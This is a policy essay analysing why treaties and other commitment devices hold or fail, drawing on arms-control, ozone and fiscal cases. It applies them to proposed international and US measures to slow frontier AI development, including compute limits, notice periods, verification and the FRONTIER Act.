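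The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites for ten more years. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 and left on 2 August. Sixteen days later, it tested a missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

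President Putin had complained in 2007 that Russia's neighbours were building such missiles while Russia could not. Russia could have left the treaty lawfully, but that would have freed the United States too. If the American accusation is right, Russia chose to breach it secretly, which let it build the missile while the United States stayed bound. A notice period can't prevent a secret breach. The United States had a second motive for leaving, because China had never joined and had many missiles of this type.

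New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and could be extended once by up to five years, which the two presidents did in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump wanted a new treaty instead, preferably one that included China. The two countries made no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Like any law with a sunset clause, New START ended by default, so nobody had to override it.

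Five countries left the 1997 treaty banning landmines in less than two months. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and all said Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made an attack on them more likely. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines widely in Ukraine. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply with the treaty before it left.

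These governments gave notice of withdrawal before any attack, to gain protection they might need years later. Whatever the military value of mines, the decision was a patient one. But the threat didn't make leaving inevitable, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the treaty.

Ukraine could not leave, because the treaty doesn't let a state at war withdraw until the war ends. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the treaty doesn't allow. The withdrawal clause was meant to keep states bound during war, when they have the most reason to leave, but it failed in the first war that seriously tested it.

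### Impatience or a rival's conduct?

The table applies the four questions used for other devices, with the most likely reason for each override.

| Treaty | Did the costly moment come? | Did a government override it? | By what route? | After how long? | Likely main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | For some members | No, but some got extra time | None | In force since 1989 | – |
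| Kyoto (Canada) | Yes | Yes | Withdrawal | 9 years | New government; earlier impatience |
| EU deficit rules | Yes | Yes | Ministers' vote | Nearly 5 years after the euro began | Impatience, weak growth |
| INF Treaty | Yes | Yes | Alleged breach, then withdrawal | At least 26 years | Rivals' missiles |
| New START | Yes | Partly | Suspension, then expiry | 12 years to suspension | Conflict over Ukraine |
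| Landmine ban (five states) | Yes | Yes | Withdrawal | 12 to 22 years | Russia's invasion of Ukraine |

Even impatient governments have an obvious reason to blame a rival, so their stated reasons prove little, and their actions are more informative. Canada and the five states that left the landmine ban gave notice well before they would gain much from leaving, which impatience alone gives a government no special reason to do. The finance ministers of 2003, by contrast, acted when the cuts were due, which is more consistent with impatience.

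The arms treaties lasted longer than the fiscal and climate promises, but they required less sacrifice while they were in force. Destroying missiles saves money once the rival has destroyed its own. Staying in these treaties meant a greater sacrifice when a rival cheated, invaded a neighbour or built weapons outside the agreement, and even a patient government might then have left.

### What the treaties that held had in common

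The Montreal Protocol and Article VIII are the best examples of treaties that partly constrained governments even under pressure. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they have several features that the failed commitments mostly lacked.

In both cases, breaking or leaving the treaty would have quickly hurt someone at home. Chemical companies would have lost foreign trade, and a government that restricted payments risked losing foreign lenders and investors. By contrast, Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol hurt no Canadian industry, and some industries welcomed it.

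The IMF's Articles of Agreement and the Montreal Protocol also gave governments a legal way to get temporary relief without leaving. The IMF's board can approve temporary restrictions, and Montreal's members approved uses of methyl bromide for a year at a time. In each case, other states decided how much relief to give. The EU's finance ministers also had that power, but they put the whole procedure on hold for two of the largest members instead of granting each a fixed amount of relief for a fixed time.

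Neither the Montreal Protocol nor the treaty commitment to keep international payments open left a major competitor free to gain from other countries' restraint. Every large producer of CFCs joined the Protocol, and a country that kept its payments open mostly benefited by attracting trade. Kyoto, the INF Treaty and the landmine ban each did not bind a state whose conduct later gave members a reason to withdraw.

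Outsiders could also see most breaches. The IMF publishes each country's restrictions, and scientists can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

The Montreal Protocol also became cheaper to comply with as companies improved the substitutes, an advantage that drafters can't write into a treaty. An AI slowdown, by contrast, would probably become more expensive each year, as the models that companies were not allowed to build became more valuable.

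## Drafting a treaty to slow AI

An AI slowdown would probably become more expensive each year, so a treaty that required one would be hardest to uphold in its later years. One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence, or AI far smarter than humans, could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out 15 articles for a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty's main aim is to stop rivals from cheating, but many of its clauses also affect how easily a member could escape its own promise.

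### What the treaty limits

The draft treaty bans any training run above 10^24 calculations. Developers need permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and anyone can train freely below 10^22. Companies may keep running existing models trained above the limit, but may not retrain them with more than 10^23 calculations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 calculations to train, so the limit was below the frontier even in 2025.

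Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. They would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

An impatient government would probably evade the research ban before the compute limit, because exceeding the compute limit means allowing a huge training run that other members may notice. To evade the research ban, it can stop enforcing it or classify a general-purpose project as an application.

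The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* has a simpler proposal. The United States and China would agree to cap how many gigawatts of new data centres they build, and other countries could join on more generous terms. The post doesn't specify the cap. Such a cap is imprecise, because a data centre can train models or serve customers, and a government could switch existing sites to training without breaking the agreement. But it covers whatever companies do in new data centres, and it doesn't require a ban on research.

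A construction cap also has the advantage of being slow to reverse. A country that left a limit on training could start a large run within days, but one that left a construction cap would have to wait for the buildings. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take twelve. An impatient government will keep the cap if leaving brings no gain for a year, so the delay works like a notice period that ministers can't repeal. It works less well if they mainly want the construction jobs, which start at once.

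### Who has to join

The draft has no article on when the treaty takes effect, but Scher and colleagues consider American and Chinese participation essential. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused.

Requiring more countries to ratify the treaty before it takes effect makes it fairer, but an impatient government can then sign, wait for the others and never have to slow down. If ten named countries must ratify and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten ratify is 35%, compared with 81% for two countries. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 needs 44 named countries and has never taken effect, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

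Starting with two members is less risky if outsiders have a strong reason to join. Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, much as the Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-damaging chemicals. A country that left would also lose access to these goods. This should somewhat deter even the United States from leaving, since American companies design most AI chips but rely on factories in Taiwan to make them.

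Scher and colleagues also describe how governments might build up to the full treaty in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese presidents issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. The two countries set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate the limits on training and research, and test ways to monitor chips.
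4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Members work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They put the solutions into practice.

Governments give up almost nothing before the fourth stage, and no date or trigger moves them from one stage to the next. A present-biased government would happily begin this process and could stay at the second stage indefinitely.

### How members check one another

Each member would have 120 days to move its AI chips into declared facilities, except for clusters no more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach the limit of 10^24 calculations. Inspectors would monitor these facilities continuously. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

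The rule on switching off chips would restrain an impatient host government as well as a dishonest one, because obstructing the inspectors would leave its own chips idle. Similarly, a run between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations can't start without written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, so a government gains nothing by keeping either away.

Surprise inspections would do much less to restrain the two main members, the United States and China. Both must approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, though, and satellites and whistleblowers might still reveal a violation.

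### Who can change the limits

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the treaty, and its decisions would need both governments' agreement. An impatient American president could not raise the limit without China's consent. The president also could not unilaterally dismiss the head of the treaty's technical body, who would serve a four-year term. That is better protection than American law now gives the heads of most agencies. This arrangement would fail if both governments became impatient together, as the EU's finance ministers did in 2003.

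Both governments must also agree to tighten the limit, which helps the one that wants faster AI development. If algorithms improve despite the research ban, the same limit permits stronger models each year, and either government can block a tighter one. The head of the technical body can tighten the limit alone in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it.

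A safer rule would lower the limit by two-thirds every year unless both governments voted against it. An impatient government would then need the other's vote to block a cut. But if the research ban worked well, an automatic cut would restrict harmless models.

### What a breach costs

The Council would also need the agreement of both the United States and China to find a member in breach, so either could block a finding against itself. The draft therefore lets members act alone. If trade restrictions and other sanctions fail, a member may sabotage a dangerous project or, as a last resort, destroy its data centres.

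Such threats might deter a small country, but they are less believable between nuclear powers. Suppose an attack would do harm worth 50, but ministers put the chance of one at 2%. The expected loss is 1, which is less than the 1.6 that the government in the running example gains by abandoning the slowdown.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a promise that the United States could make without a treaty. It would commit never to use very powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. This promise is much narrower than the draft treaty because it doesn't limit AI development. But the paper's analysis of which penalties make a promise believable also applies to a slowdown.

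Patell and Guest point out that a cost a government pays whether or not it keeps its word can't influence its later decision to keep it. Heavy spending on inspection equipment, for example, may suggest sincerity, but the money is gone either way. A public promise works better because the government loses standing only if it breaks the promise. Even so, they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

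They find escrow more promising, in which a government hands over valuable assets and gets them back only if it keeps its promise. If the United States had left assets worth 5.6 with a neutral country and lost them the day it began a forbidden run, the penalty would be immediate and would match the override cost calculated earlier. But very powerful AI might be worth more than any realistic deposit, and new leaders may value that power more than the leaders who made the promise did.

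Patell and Guest also consider building AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty, whoever asks. If this worked, it would remove the option of using AI for such attacks instead of penalising it. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Other countries would also have to believe that the United States had no secret models without the restriction.

### Three months' notice or twelve

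The draft requires twelve months' notice to leave, while Finke recommends four. Suppose a member could train a much stronger model within six months of leaving, and a country outside the treaty starts building a data centre on the day the member gives notice. If the outsider finishes the data centre in four months and trains a similar model in six, it has its model ten months after the notice.

| Notice period | Member can start training | Member has the model | Compared with the outsider | If no outsider is racing, an impatient member |
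|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | After 3 months | After 9 months | 1 month ahead | Leaves |
| 4 months | After 4 months | After 10 months | Level | Leaves |
| 12 months | After 12 months | After 18 months | 8 months behind | Stays |

The last column follows from the earlier comparison of notice periods and sets aside any extra value of the new model.

Now suppose the new model is worth an extra 5 to the country. With twelve months' notice, the model arrives next year, so leaving brings a discounted gain of 0.6 × (10 + 5), or 9. The slowdown's discounted benefit is only 8.4, so the government leaves. A patient government would also leave, because 15 is more than 14. The longer notice period therefore stops a government from leaving out of impatience, but not from leaving because it thinks the new model is worth the risk.

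A longer notice period also gives other members more time to respond. They would have 18 months between the announcement and the new model instead of nine, which is long enough to negotiate, impose sanctions or give notice themselves. But the departing country can also use those months to prepare. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which had a two-year notice period. Its navy was already studying designs for battleships far above the treaty's size limit, and it began building the first one less than a year after the treaty expired.

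A notice period can't stop a government from openly breaking the treaty. With 100,000 H100s, a country could pass the draft's limit in under three hours and finish a training run a thousand times that size in about four months. If the new model is worth 5 and arrives this year, a government that ignores its notice period gains 15 and gives up 8.4, so the penalty would have to exceed 6.6 to deter this.

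The draft tries to make leaving less useful by requiring a departing country to surrender or destroy its large chip clusters first. If the country complied, the six months in the example would become much longer. But a government determined to train a stronger model would gain little from leaving lawfully, so it might be more tempted to cheat.

Finke chose four months so that a member could keep up with an outsider building at top speed. The table shows how serious a problem such an outsider would be, but a drafter can address it without letting members leave so quickly. If an outsider threatened both the United States and China, they could agree to raise the limit for everybody at once. This wouldn't help if only one of them saw the danger.

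The withdrawal clause should also state that a cancelled notice has no effect and that any new notice must run for the full period. Otherwise a government could serve most of its notice in advance and later leave with little warning. North Korea gave three months' notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then suspended the notice one day before the period ended. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day.

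### When the treaty ends

The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the limits once researchers had a record, over several years, of solving problems in AI alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. They would also want strong protection against misuse. These suggestions are in the commentary, and the treaty itself doesn't define success. Finke found the same gap in past treaties, which include rules for how a member can leave but no test of whether the treaty has achieved its purpose.

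Finke would end the agreement after five years. In that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. An impatient member could therefore escape the limits by refusing to agree, which is the usual weakness of a sunset clause. Finke also warns that companies would prepare for the expiry date, and development could surge as soon as the limits ended.

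Governments may accept five-year limits more readily than permanent ones, and a treaty has no effect unless they sign it. A drafter could keep Finke's organisation but reverse the default, so that the limits continued after five years unless members agreed that the conditions had been met. Cautious members could then block relaxation unreasonably, but frustrated members would still have the right to leave with notice.

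### Where governments stand in late 2026

No government is negotiating anything like this draft. Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). When President Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

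The Trump-Xi summit produced a dialogue on AI but no binding limits. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay "under human control". China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

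The incident channel resembles the second stage that Scher and colleagues describe. It could help the two governments build the contacts they would need to negotiate limits, but it doesn't require anyone to slow down, and either government can stop answering at any time.

The United Nations is further from setting limits. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither covers military uses or has the power to restrict development. A month later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take control of AI. China has been more willing to work through such bodies and proposed a new organisation for cooperation on AI in July 2025, though supporting a forum is much easier for a government than accepting inspectors.

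### Is such a treaty out of reach?

Verification is hardest for small sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could exceed the treaty's limit in 12 days, but it would need more than thirty years to complete a training run a thousand times larger. Someone cheating with a cluster this small could therefore break the rule without getting close to the largest models, unless better algorithms made small runs much more powerful.

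Models that companies have already trained are a bigger problem. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they didn't think existing models could do much to advance AI research. They warned that once models could, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used them, which would be more intrusive than monitoring training alone. By September 2026, Amodei was citing AI's growing role in building newer models as a reason to slow down, so the draft's monitoring rules were partly out of date within a year.

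Neither the United States nor China would accept the other's word, so the draft lets each run its own checks and gives both everything the inspectors collect. In reply to the general worry about mistrust, Continuations points out that the United States and the Soviet Union didn't trust each other either, yet still set up nuclear inspections. The largest data centres should be easier to find than uranium enrichment plants, because they are visible from space and give off a lot of heat.

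The military value of AI is a harder obstacle. The more a government expects to gain from being far ahead, the larger the penalty needed to stop it breaking the treaty. The draft also allows lighter inspection of sensitive military sites, where a government would have most reason to hide a project. But each country has reason to fear the other's lead. Patell and Guest discuss whether a country might go to war to prevent such a lead, though researchers disagree about how likely this is. If neither government is confident of winning the race, both may prefer a limit they can check.

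Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even a treaty that worked would have serious disadvantages. People would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and investors would lose money. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to track researchers and chips. Scher and colleagues reply that unrestricted development could give even more power to the few people who control a superintelligence.

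They also accept that governments don't yet want such a treaty, and better drafting can't change that by itself.

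## Putting agency, statute and treaty into one design

A government that wanted a binding slowdown could combine an agency, a statute and a treaty. The euro and the phase-out of ozone-damaging chemicals both use more than one of these devices, and both have lasted for over 25 years.

### The European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) has set interest rates for the euro countries since 1999. The six members of its executive board each serve a single eight-year term. The EU's treaties forbid the bank to take instructions from governments or to lend to them directly. Each country's own laws must also protect the governor of its national central bank, who helps to set the euro's interest rates.

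All 27 EU states would have to ratify any change to these rules. If each independently had a 90% chance of doing so, the chance of all 27 ratifying would be about 6%. The real odds are probably worse, because countries with little debt have no reason to help indebted ones borrow cheaply.

The clearest test came in 2023, when Italy's public debt was far larger than its yearly GDP. In June, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni told parliament that further rate rises might do more harm than inflation. The ECB raised rates in July and again in September, and Italy's government, which wanted looser monetary policy, had no practical way to get it.

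The treaties protect the ECB less well against quieter influence. The bank began raising rates only in July 2022, when inflation was close to 9%, and some economists suspected it had waited because it was worried about indebted governments. The ECB said it had expected inflation to fall by itself. In earlier years it had also bought huge amounts of government debt from investors. KBC Bank's *ECB Independence Under Political Pressure* (2026) concedes that the line between such purchases and printing money for governments was not always clear.

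A harder test may come from France, where presidential candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon has, according to KBC Bank, proposed that the central bank cancel the French government bonds it holds or turn them into perpetual bonds that pay no interest. A president could not make that legal alone but could try it illegally. The outcome would then depend on whether the central bank refused, what the courts did and how quickly lenders lost confidence.

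The EU's treaties also contain the deficit limit that France and Germany escaped in 2003. Changing that limit would have required every member state's agreement too, but the finance ministers could stop enforcing it with a single vote. The ECB can raise interest rates without a vote from ministers. The two commitments had much the same legal status, but only the ECB's independence held, and governments couldn't abandon it by failing to act.

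### The ozone treaty and the Clean Air Act

The United States carries out the Montreal Protocol through Title VI of its Clean Air Act, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces. Congress added Title VI in 1990 as part of the country's commitment to the treaty, according to the EPA's *Regulating Ozone-Depleting Substances Under the Clean Air Act*. The statute itself requires a complete phase-out of CFCs and halons, as the EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* explains. If the statute and the Protocol conflict, the stricter provision applies, according to the text published by GovInfo.

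A president who gave a year's notice and withdrew from the Protocol would therefore leave the domestic ban in place, because lifting it would take a new law. If Congress repealed Title VI instead, the United States would still have its treaty obligations, and American companies would risk losing trade if the country ignored them.

Methyl bromide, a pest-killing gas that American farmers wanted to keep using, illustrates how a statute and a treaty work together. Title VI originally required production to end by 2001. In October 1998, a little over two years before the ban was due, Congress postponed it to 2005, the Protocol's deadline for rich countries, and told the EPA not to move faster than the Protocol. Congress had overridden its own statute but stayed within the treaty's limit. After 2005, farmers who wanted more methyl bromide needed the consent of the Protocol's other members.

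But American courts don't enforce everything a treaty's members decide. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the members' yearly decisions on how much methyl bromide the United States could use were not binding in domestic law. If an AI treaty let a council tighten the limit each year, Congress would have to write that power into the statute as well, or the domestic limit might stay where it was.

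### Testing a combined design

We can use the running example to test a similar design for AI. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much a real government would lose from an override.

As before, the government counts the slowdown's benefit of 14 as 8.4, so it must stand to lose at least *c* − 8.4 on the day if it overrides. That is 1.6 when the slowdown costs 10, and 4.6 when it costs 13. The slowdown is worth having in both cases.

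Suppose the government loses 1 by dismissing an agency head whom it can remove at will, and 3 by passing a new law. If it has to do both to override a slowdown, it loses 4, so the slowdown survives if it costs 10 but fails if it costs 13. But Congress can usually repeal a limit and abolish the agency in the same bill, in which case the government loses only 3. A slowdown that costs 12 survives only if the government would lose at least 3.6 by overriding it, so a loss of 4 is enough to protect it and a loss of 3 is not.

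If a treaty with a year's notice is added, the government has to decide a year ahead whether to leave. It stays if the slowdown will cost 10 or 13, since even at 13 the discounted cost is 7.8 and the discounted benefit is 8.4. If the slowdown will cost 15, the discounted cost is 9, so the government gives notice. The long-run judgement agrees, because 15 is more than the undiscounted benefit of 14.

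This works only if openly breaking the treaty does enough damage. Suppose a breach damages the country's standing by 5, but only a year later, so ministers count it as 3. That deters them when the burden of the slowdown is 10, but not when it is 13.

A domestic limit that doesn't depend on the treaty, such as Title VI, closes this gap. To escape quickly, the government would have to break the treaty and also pass a law. It would lose 6 even if the same law abolished the agency, because other countries would react to the breach whatever the government did at home.

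| Design | Loss from a sudden override | Holds at 10? | Holds at 12? | Holds at 13? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency head removable at will | 1 | No | No | No |
| Statute | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Agency and statute, two separate acts | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agency and statute, one vote removes both | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Treaty, openly broken | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Treaty, agency and statute, one vote removes the last two | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

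The full design has a drawback when the slowdown turns out to be a mistake. If the slowdown will cost 15, the government, looking a year ahead, gains only 0.6 from a lawful exit, which is too little to justify the trouble of repealing the statute. Unless ministers foresee their own impatience, they will stay in the treaty and then break it when the year arrives, because escaping will then gain them 6.6.

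A drafter could prevent this by making the domestic limit end automatically once a treaty exit has run its full notice period. An orderly exit would then be easy, and a sudden one would still carry a penalty of 6. But American presidents have long left treaties without asking Congress, so one person could end the whole slowdown by waiting a year. Title VI doesn't allow that. A drafter who worries mostly about impatience should probably link the domestic limit to the treaty, and one who worries about a single president's judgement should keep them separate.

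### Counting decisions instead of layers

Two commitment devices are little better than one if a government can remove both with a single vote. A better measure of a design's strength is the number of separate decisions, each of which someone could refuse to make, that the government's easiest way out requires. For example, Medicare's cost-cutting board was backed by a fallback duty on the health secretary and a special procedure for abolition, but Congress removed all three in one budget deal.

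This is a rule of thumb drawn from a few cases, but it fits a wider theory. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that policies become harder to change as more people have to agree and as their preferences grow further apart. Adding someone who wants the same thing as the others makes change no harder. Philip Keefer and David Stasavage found in *The Limits of Delegation* (2003) that central bank independence was more likely to hold down inflation where several political actors could block one another. So a president, House and Senate from the same party may count as little more than one check on changing a policy, while a rival government with a veto clearly counts as a second.

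The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closer than most American bills to combining all three devices. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would pause development by statute and create an AI department, which would have to pursue international agreements with the State Department's help. But a duty to seek a treaty binds nobody abroad, and a later Congress could repeal both the pause and the department. On the example's numbers, that holds only while the slowdown costs less than 11.4.

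The bill's breadth would also make the pause more burdensome. It would ban any system with a listed "precursor" trait, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say current models already have this capacity. Representative Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement for the next Congress. If a narrower ban were less burdensome and kept most of the benefit, the same single vote might be enough to protect it.

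### Ten questions for any proposal

1. What does it restrict, and could an outsider tell if a company broke the limit?
2. When does the burden start, and who can postpone that date?
3. If nobody acts, does the limit apply or lapse?
4. Who decides whether it applies, and who can dismiss them?
5. What is the government's easiest way out, counting vacancies, exemptions and weak enforcement as well as repeal?
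6. How many people who could refuse have to agree to that way out, and do they want different things?
7. What would ministers themselves lose by taking it, and how soon?
8. How long must the government wait between announcing an exit and being free?
9. Can the limit end if researchers find that it isn't worthwhile, or if a rival pulls ahead?
10. Does it also bind the main rivals?

The questions about the default and the easiest way out matter most, because a bad answer to either can make the rest irrelevant.

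They can also show what a proposal leaves out. On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations sent Senate leaders their minimum requirements for a federal AI law, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. State laws would give a president fewer ways to escape a commitment, but the organisations asked for nothing that would make the federal standards harder to repeal.

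### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with Representative Trahan among the original co-sponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The answers below apply to that July text and draw mainly on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

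| Question | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|
| What it restricts | Development, release or internal use of a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Start of the burden | When the Commerce Secretary issues an order; the main rules are due within 180 days |
| Default | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days |
| Who decides | The Secretary, whom the president can dismiss |
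| Easiest way out | Issue no order, or let one expire |
| People who must agree to that | None besides the Secretary |
| What ministers lose | Perhaps some embarrassment |
| Notice period | None |
| Release for good reasons | The Secretary must lift an order once the risk has passed |
| Rivals abroad | Not bound |

The bill is a weak commitment device for a slowdown. The first, provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding of danger. Keeping a model off the market for a year would therefore take five orders. If the Secretary had an 80% chance of issuing each one, independently of the others, the halt would have about a one-in-three chance of lasting the year.

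These orders are designed for emergencies, when present bias is less of a problem. If a halt causes a loss of 10 and prevents a harm of 14 this year, even an impatient government compares 10 with 14 and acts. The bill is therefore most likely to work where a government least needs a commitment device. Because the risk has to be imminent, the bill would do little about a danger a year or two away.

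The office that would run the rest of the scheme also has little protection. The LessWrong post *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill creates the office in a single line of its definitions, and that line sets no term for the office's head.

The bill does better on enforcement. State attorneys general who opt in could sue companies that break the reporting and audit rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. They could still sue if a president told federal lawyers not to. But the July text would stop states from imposing their own frontier safety duties on developers in those areas. The revised version that Hashim and colleagues examined in December leaves stronger state laws in place, so states could again make some decisions independently of the federal government.

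An automatic halt would improve the bill more than a new layer of oversight. Private verifiers already have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The law could make a halt begin on referral and continue until the Secretary published a finding that the model was safe enough. An impatient Secretary would then have to sign that finding and could not just ignore the referral. Companies would object that a private firm could stop their work by mistake, and the courts might object to giving it that power. A deadline for the Secretary's answer would reduce the first problem, provided that the halt continued if the Secretary missed it and the company could go to court for a decision.
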